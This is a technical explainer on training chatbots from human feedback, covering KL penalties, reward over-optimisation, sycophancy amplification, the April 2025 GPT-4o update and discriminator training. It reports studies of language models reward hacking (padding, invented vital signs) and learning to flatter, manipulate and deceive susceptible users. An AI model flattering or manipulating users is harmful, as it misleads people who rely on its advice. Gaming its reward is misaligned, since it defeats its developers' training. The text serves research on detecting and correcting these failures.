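The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in practice, the software subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the reply.

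The best possible $p$ has a simple form. Define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Putting this into the objective cancels $p_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

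The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So the objective is highest when $p=p^*$, and the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

For the trader, $e^r$ is 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. With $\beta=1$, multiplying these values by the reference probabilities gives 3, 1.6 and 0.1, and dividing by their total of 4.7 gives the new probabilities. With $\beta=0.25$, the factors are the fourth powers of $e^r$, which are 1,296, 256 and 1.

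| Reply | Reference | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 50% | 54% | 64% | 86% |
| B, candid | 40% | 39% | 34% | 14% |
| C, a shrug | 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.01% |

Raters were split 60 to 40 between A and B, yet at $\beta=0.25$ the generator produces A more than six times as often as B. The reward model reflects the raters' preferences accurately, but the gap widens because the penalty is weak.

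If the reference model flattered 1% of the time and gave the candid reply 89% of the time, A would rise only to 1.6% at $\beta=1$ and 5.4% at $\beta=0.25$. A reply with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

Adding a constant to all three scores changes nothing, but doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the reward.

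With three replies, the optimum is easy to work out by hand. Khalaf and colleagues explain that sampling exactly from a language model's optimum would require summing over every possible continuation of the reply before choosing each token. Methods such as PPO only approximate the optimum, so a real generator may differ from it.

### Learning from logged conversations

Offline learning uses past conversations. It is cheap, and developers can test the new generator before any user talks to it, which matters because people sometimes teach live chatbots to be abusive. Its weakness is that the logs record users' reactions only to the replies they saw.

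This is a serious problem for Q-learning, which the Alexa Prize team had used to choose among ready-made replies. When an agent writes its own sentences, Q-learning has to estimate the future reward of every possible next token. Training moves the estimate for a token towards the reward received plus the highest estimate at the next position. With 20,000 possible tokens, many of which never occur in that position in the logs, some estimates will be far too high by chance, and taking the highest selects those. An offline agent can't try an overrated token and correct the estimate from the result, as a live agent would, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier tokens.

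*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) tested whether a KL penalty would help. The MIT team put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. Its reward combined several signs of a good conversation, including cheerful messages from the user, laughter (counted by how often the user typed "ha"), long answers, long conversations, similarity between message and reply, and questions from the chatbot. The team trained new versions on the logs and put them online. Ninety paid workers chatted with them and gave 718 sets of ratings, scoring quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35.

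Without the penalty, plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that asked a question every turn and always used all 30 tokens it was allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Versions with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Their total scores ranged from 13.98 to 14.67, compared with 10.58 to 11.91 for versions without it. The lowest-scoring method sampled likely tokens from the original model and chose the one with the highest estimated reward, similar to best-of-N for single tokens. Restricting the choice to likely tokens didn't help when the reward estimates were wrong.

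These results show that the penalty prevented a lot of damage, but not that the training improved the chatbot. In a footnote, the team reported that the trained versions drew better reactions from users than the original model but no better ratings of quality. The follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives the original model's total as 18.59, almost four points above the best trained version.

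The follow-up also repeated the experiment with a simpler starting model, 45,179 logged exchanges and 80 new raters, who had to chat for at least six turns instead of three.

| Version | KL penalty | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, imitation only | None needed | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning | No | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning, more cautious estimates | No | 11.07 | 9.38 |
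| Highest estimate among likely tokens | No | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Q-learning, softened maximum | Yes | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The penalty again improved the results, but the original model still beat the trained versions. The widest gap was in diversity, where the original scored 4.05 and the best trained version 2.65. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the chatbots to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the logs. The offline method also did poorly in Saleh's comparison, which shares several authors with these studies. It scored 11.17 out of 28, well below both imitation alone and REINFORCE on fresh replies, which were nearly level. Learning from logs seems to have caused much of the harm, though a crude reward probably contributed.

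### Votes, moods and follow-up messages

The MIT website also had buttons for voting individual replies up or down. The workers were told to use them but seldom did. In 2019, a chatbot trained only on votes, with the penalty, scored 13.00, while one trained only on the mood of the user's next message scored 15.40. The team concluded that reactions people give anyway are a better source of rewards than votes, because they provide a score for every reply.

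That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error on each total was about 1.5 and mood was the best of eight rewards. In the 2020 experiment, votes scored slightly higher than mood, 14.53 to 14.40, and the best single reward was a hand-written one against repetition, at 15.48. There were too few votes to train on, but the team used them to help decide which reactions to reward. They compared upvoted and downvoted replies, and dropped conversation length because upvoted replies didn't score higher on it.

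Rewarding an adviser based on the user's mood is also risky. The lucky trader would be delighted by A and irritated by B, so a reward based on the trader's next message would favour A even more strongly than the raters did.

Explicit feedback is still scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It describes a reward model fitted to the behaviour of 59 paid workers as they read a chatbot's answers. Training on this model's predictions improved the answers more than training on those of a standard reward model that sees only the text. The study covered questions about Wikipedia topics, which is a different task from consoling somebody.

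The user's next message contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it is hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up may continue the task rather than correct the last reply. It may also express one person's taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and reports that only 47.9% of the corrections in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

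Two language models revised 1,000 faulty replies from real conversations, with and without the user's correction. The correction raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. A strong language model then judged which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with the correction had solved the problem. It picked the right revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller's. These figures are rough, because a human check agreed only weakly with the verdicts on which real problems had been solved. In a cleaner test with deliberately planted errors, the judge still picked the right revision only 55% of the time for the larger model. A reward that relies on such a judge could therefore penalise corrections that users had asked for.

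Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid a separate reward model. They show the generator the user's next message, $o$, and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the earlier reply:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,o,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

This number replaces the reward minus the baseline in the policy gradient. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the generator assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training makes them less likely.

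The team trained four small models on 14,000 logged conversations from WildChat. One model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Another's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The method works best on the generator's own replies, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in the logs. An exact correction would weight each reply by how likely the generator was to write it, relative to the model that wrote it. WildChat doesn't include those models' probabilities, so the updates were biased.

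*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from a fixed set of user conversations. It predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but does not test this.

### What the penalty leaves uncorrected

In the trader's case, no value of $\beta$ makes the candid reply, B, more common than the 40% it started with, because the penalty only controls how far the generator moves in the direction set by the reward. With a strong penalty, B stays near 40%, and it becomes less common as the penalty weakens.

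Han's team used a KL penalty, but their chatbot still learned to say goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the heaviest weight on hearts. The original chatbot already said "bye" now and then, so saying it about four times as often added little to the KL penalty. The chatbots trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

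*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty "does not repair the proxy itself", meaning the learned reward. It also cites large training runs that worked well without a penalty, but those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used a rule to compute the reward. A generator has far fewer ways to exploit a rule that checks an answer than to exploit a model that predicts whether people will like a reply, so the success of those runs is weak evidence for dropping the penalty in conversation.

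Another approach is to keep the generator where the reward model is accurate, even if that is far from the starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises steep gradients, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the generator barely affect the reward. The reward model tended to be more accurate there, and the resulting generators beat those trained with a KL penalty in comparisons judged by a GPT model. This can reduce the reward model's errors about what raters prefer, but it doesn't help the trader if the raters really do prefer A.

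## How optimising for human approval goes wrong

Training on people's ratings can fail for three reasons. The reward model may inaccurately score replies unlike those it was trained on, as ADEM did when it gave its highest scores to irrelevant tweets. Raters may respond to surface features such as length or a confident tone, which often accompany good answers without making them good. Raters may also sincerely prefer a reply that is bad for them, as the lucky trader might prefer the flattering reply A.

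More ratings of the same kind reduce only the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer. If raters favour padding or flattery, a larger sample measures that preference more precisely. To correct for it, developers have to change which replies they show raters, whom they ask or what they ask.

### When more optimisation makes replies worse

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models and measured true quality by the large model's score, which they called the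 gold reward.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold reward peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original generators, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ means a bigger early gain, and a larger $b$ means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$, where the slope $a-2bd$ is zero, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

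The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, quality would peak at $d=2$, a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per message. Drawing more samples would make the chosen replies worse. The team devised the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. On average, the share of any gain in score that is real is

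$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to replies outside the range that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained generators wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

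Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger generator started out better and gained less, but over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

This set-up leaves out the raters' faults, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, the gold reward would have risen as the generator learned to flatter, and the curve would have shown no problem. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

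### What extra comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

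where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among replies and $p$ is the share of replies that could answer a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data carry no information about any others. The generator can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and this grows very slowly.

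To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. A line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and for about 95% when the labels were noisy. For the smallest reward model, a line in $M$ accounted for only 57%. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well as the best fit, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

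Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 1.02. By the same formula, another improvement of that size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

As a rule of thumb, the theory also suggests that developers let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that the qualities of different replies are unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalises to some extent to replies outside its training data. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-N and a calculated version of the KL-penalised optimum, without training a generator or collecting human judgements.

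### Rating the replies that training produces

Since extra comparisons of ordinary replies bring so little, it makes sense to collect ratings where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Christiano's team did this with their simulated robots in 2017. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gold reward is

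$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

so fresh ratings add $bd\log k$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.36 and is back to zero at $d=7.4$. Four rounds covering that same distance would reach 5.1. The estimate is probably far too optimistic, because it assumes that every round starts with the same easy gains as the first. Gao and colleagues didn't test it. They also note that fresh ratings do nothing about the loss from random noise, which is part of $a$.

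Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Developers can score each reply by the lowest score that any member gives it. Suppose three models give a strange reply 4, 1 and −2. Its average is 1, but using the lowest score, −2, discourages the agent from producing it. If they give the flattering reply A 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9, using the lowest score changes almost nothing, because all three models learned the same preference from the same raters. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

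Each round of fresh ratings requires a new batch of labels and a new training run. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) try to find the reward's mistakes before training starts. This is hard because the worst mistakes may concern replies that the generator hardly ever writes before training, so a random sample of its replies will miss them.

Their method, envelope sampling, considers all the corrected rewards that lie reasonably close to the current one. For each possible reply $y$, it takes the highest probability that the reply would have after training on any of those rewards. It then scales these values so that they add up to 1:

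$$q(y)=\frac{\max_f p_f(y)}{\sum_{y'}\max_f p_f(y')}$$

Here $p_f$ is the generator after training on reward $f$, and $q(y)$ is the probability of choosing reply $y$ for labelling. In practice, developers can train a trial copy of the generator on the current reward, sample its replies, and keep the less probable ones more often.

The team tested this on trivia questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The generator could give only the right answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. Training it on a reward from a language model instructed to favour agreement raised this error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the reward with 256 labelled answers drawn from the original generator left the error rate above 33%, because almost all of those answers were right. With 256 answers from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at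 least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

In a second experiment, a generator wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The reward favoured complete notes, so it gave too high a score to notes with invented vital signs. The team labelled eight notes and had a language model rewrite the scoring rubric based on those labels. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes came from the original generator, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The figure before training was 1.6%. The experiment used a GPT model in place of physicians.

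These are large improvements for so few labels, but they depend on the labels being correct. The trivia experiment took its labels from an answer key. If the team had instead asked people who enjoy being agreed with, envelope sampling would have found the sycophantic answers efficiently, and the raters would have approved them.

### Length and confidence

Length is the best-known surface feature, and it can mislead in two ways. The reward model may overestimate how much people like long replies. Comparisons between good short replies and bad long ones should correct this. Or the raters themselves may prefer the longer reply even when its extra words add nothing.

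Even a slight preference among raters can make a generator pad its replies much more often. Suppose a generator pads half its replies, and raters choose a padded reply over the same reply without padding 55% of the time. The reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.2$. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.25$, training multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{0.2/0.25}=2.2$, so the share of padded replies rises from 50% to 69%. If each further addition of padding earns another 0.2, the reward keeps rising with length.

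In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group wordiness with sycophancy, excessive politeness and formatting tricks. They argue that a single score can't capture everything people value, so it tends to keep the features that are easy to measure. Adding words is also easier for a generator than reasoning better. This account explains why surface features so often go wrong first, though it would fit almost any fault in a learned reward.

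Developers can subtract the measured effect of padding from the reward, 0.2 in this example. They have to distinguish padding from useful detail, because a fixed penalty per word would also lower the reward for a thorough answer to a hard question. Rewarding the agent for sounding human may also discourage padding.

Better training data might have stopped Bai's reward model from scoring wrong figures above an honest "I don't know". Raters' bias towards confident replies is harder to correct, because a rater who can't check the figures has little to go on except how sure the reply sounds. Adding more raters who can't check the figures won't help, but giving raters time, sources or relevant expertise might.

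### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy combines all these problems, because agreement is easy to produce, pleasant to read and sometimes correct. Shapira and colleagues, whose check for flattery compares average rewards, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. They consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and divide the replies into those that endorse the belief and those that don't.

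Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's replies that endorse the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The best generator under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the share of endorsing replies changes by

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

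Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. It changes little if $p$ is close to 0, that is, if the generator almost never gives in to the user.

Suppose the trader wrongly believes they have a gift for trading. Reply A endorses the belief, while B and C don't. With $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 6 and $m_0$ is $(0.4\times4+0.1\times1)/0.5=3.4$. The share of flattering replies rises from 50% to 64%, as in the earlier table.

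With a strong penalty, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the condition reduces to whether endorsing replies have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring replies dominate the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, which can reverse the effect of training. Suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, while a fifth of the corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, so that corrections average 0.6. With $\beta=4$, $m_1$ is 1.28 and $m_0$ is 1.22, so training increases sycophancy. With $\beta=1$, they are 2.72 and 4.82, so training reduces it. A longer run can therefore have the opposite effect to a short trial run.

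Best-of-N behaves similarly. It increases sycophancy when endorsing replies are over-represented among the highest scores.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, endorsing replies get the higher average reward exactly when

$$\text{average of }\ \ln\frac{P(\text{endorsing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}\ >0$$

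over such pairs. It isn't enough that raters usually choose the endorsing reply. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose endorsement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are $0.9\times0.405-0.1\times4.595=-0.095$, so the reward slightly favours correction. When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the raters' bias has to exceed the fitting error before the theory can guarantee a reward gap.

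To see how common such gaps are, the team took factual questions and added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A generator trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

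These figures mean the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the measured gap may also come from style, because the instructions for writing endorsing replies could have made those replies more assertive or encouraging. The team didn't control for length or tone.

They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake. Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues loosely fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena users, who rate answers to their own questions, strongly preferred agreement with false moral or interpersonal claims. In Bai's data from paid crowdworkers, the preference was only 3.4 points, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

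### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For the trader with $\beta=1$, this is $\ln(6/3.4)=0.57$, which lowers A's reward from 1.79 to 1.22. After training, A stays at 50%, B rises from 40% to 47%, and C falls to 3%. The team prove that, of all generators no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Training can therefore still favour a good reply over a noncommittal one.

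The correction only keeps sycophancy at its original level, so half the trader's replies are still flattering. Calculating $\lambda$ for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one value for all prompts with false beliefs. Developers also need a program that recognises both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, and a generator may learn to flatter in ways the program doesn't detect. They didn't train a generator with their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

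A crude correction for sycophancy could make the agent stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four leading models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

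The models also deferred to the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy comes partly from giving unsupported claims too much weight as evidence, not just from seeking approval. That is plausible for trivia, but training on approval could still have contributed by strengthening a habit of deferring that persists when the user won't see the answer. Whatever the cause, a test for sycophancy should also check whether the agent still accepts a good correction.

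### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger and doubts. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

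A new reward doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores the candid reply B 0.5 points higher than A, while the thumbs reward scores A 2 points higher than B. A gets the higher combined score once the thumbs reward has more than a fifth of the total weight. OpenAI didn't give the weights or describe a test without the thumbs reward, so the accounts don't establish how much of the change that reward caused.

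OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Automatic evaluations of behaviour found nothing wrong, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training on thumbs ratings should improve those measures whether or not the advice gets better, so the trial provided little independent evidence. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

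OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to run trials with volunteers and to emphasise long-term satisfaction more in training. The emphasis on long-term satisfaction addresses the source of the problem most directly, because it changes what the ratings measure. It is also the hardest change to carry out, because a user's satisfaction months later depends on much besides the chatbot.

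### Pressure from judges and user profiles

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness rubric rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded not correcting users even when they were wrong.

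The team trained copies of a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics, and others on rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. They tested all of them on about 3,300 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on a neutral rubric. The gap between the two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The effect is modest, given that the team picked the values most likely to show it. With 20 values picked at random, the first group's rate was higher for some values and lower for others.

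Information about the user had a larger effect, without further training. The team gave 14 models the same messages, preceded by different material.

| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
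| Long conversation containing personal material, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of somebody else | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The users were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they suggest that an agent that passes a test with anonymous prompts can still flatter users it knows something about. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

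For human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a wider range of annotators and measuring separately how often raters reward agreement with valid claims and with invalid ones. In the three datasets they studied, preferred replies were often more agreeable because the user was right. Discarding all such comparisons would teach the reward model to penalise justified agreement. The team didn't train a reward model on rebalanced data, so the benefit is untested.

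### Learning whom to manipulate

A generator can also learn from the reward to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated feedback in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

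Such behaviour barely changes the average quality of advice. If quality falls from 4 to 1 for 2% of users and stays the same for the rest, the average drops by only 0.06. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find an average of two with susceptible users, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Developers would have to test the agent separately on people who are lonely, credulous or, like the trader, elated by a run of luck.

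The users in this experiment were simulated, and their susceptibility was part of the design, so it shows what training on user feedback can produce but not how often it does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a milder difference in existing models. With no profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. The study didn't examine what caused this difference, so it doesn't replicate the experiment.

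## Why discriminator training breaks down and how to keep it stable

Training against a discriminator can fail in two opposite ways. If the discriminator becomes too accurate, every generated reply scores near zero, so the generator learns almost nothing. If developers freeze the discriminator, the generator finds replies that fool it and soon produces almost nothing but those.

### When every reply scores near zero

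Li et al. (2017) kept the generator learning through these breakdowns by training it on human replies. The form of the reward also matters. Discriminator probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 are almost the same reward when used directly, but their log-odds, $\log(D/(1-D))$, are −4.60 and −3.89, a gap of 0.70.

Many recent systems also rescale the rewards. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that samples several replies to one prompt and gives reply $i$ the weight

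$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The weights are equally large whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 0.70.

Rescaling lets the generator learn from tiny differences in score, but it magnifies errors just as much. A discriminator that detects machine text by a single feature, such as perfect punctuation, can classify every reply correctly even though its ranking of the generator's replies is mostly noise. The generator then makes full-sized updates in random directions.

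Rescaling can't help a yes-or-no reward when every reply in a group fails. If 1% of replies pass as human, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a pass. In the other groups every reward is zero, so every weight is zero too.

### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

The lucky trader's three replies show the opposite failure. An ideal discriminator's log-odds are $\log h(y)-\log g(y)$, where $h$ and $g$ are the probabilities that people and the original generator give reply $y$. If this is the reward and the KL penalty uses the original generator as its reference, the best generator is

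$$p^*(y)\;\propto\; g(y)\left(\frac{h(y)}{g(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, $g$ cancels and leaves exactly the human probabilities. With $\beta=0.25$, the ratio is raised to the fourth power, so for reply C, the shrug, it grows from 7 to 2,401.

| Reply | Original generator | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.0003% |
| B, candid | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.01% |
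| C, a shrug | 10% | 20% | 70% | 99.99% |

People shrug 70% of the time, but at $\beta=0.25$ the generator shrugs almost every time. This narrowing to a few outputs is called mode collapse. The discriminator's scores in this example correctly reflect that the original generator shrugged too rarely, but the discriminator has not been updated since the generator changed.

Retraining the discriminator after the collapse would reverse the rewards: C would score −0.36, B +7.6 and A +10.3. But the generator would write B only about once in 9,600 replies and A once in 300,000, so it would hardly ever sample the replies it should return to. The discriminator has to be retrained before A and B become that rare.

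Real discriminators also make mistakes, so a generator may settle on something that no person would write.

### Why researchers lost interest

Early adversarial systems struggled with poor discriminators. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, warned that the reward from a poor discriminator "can be very sparse and unstable", which may leave the generator stuck writing mediocre replies or producing nonsense. They proposed a reward model based on inverse reinforcement learning, which is meant to infer the reward that would explain the human replies. They reported that it produced more high-quality replies than earlier methods.

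A more basic objection was that imitation could do the same job with less trouble. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared adversarial text generators with ones trained by imitation, on synthetic data and on long texts. It measured quality and diversity together, because a generator can raise the average quality of its sentences by leaving out unusual ones.

Developers can make the same trade without a discriminator by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the generator favors its most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, then rescaled so they add up to 1. If the trader's three replies were single tokens, their probabilities would change from 50%, 40% and 10% to 60%, 38% and 2%. In the experiments, the imitation-trained models reliably beat the adversarial ones on quality and diversity together, and lowering the temperature was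 enough to produce the best samples.

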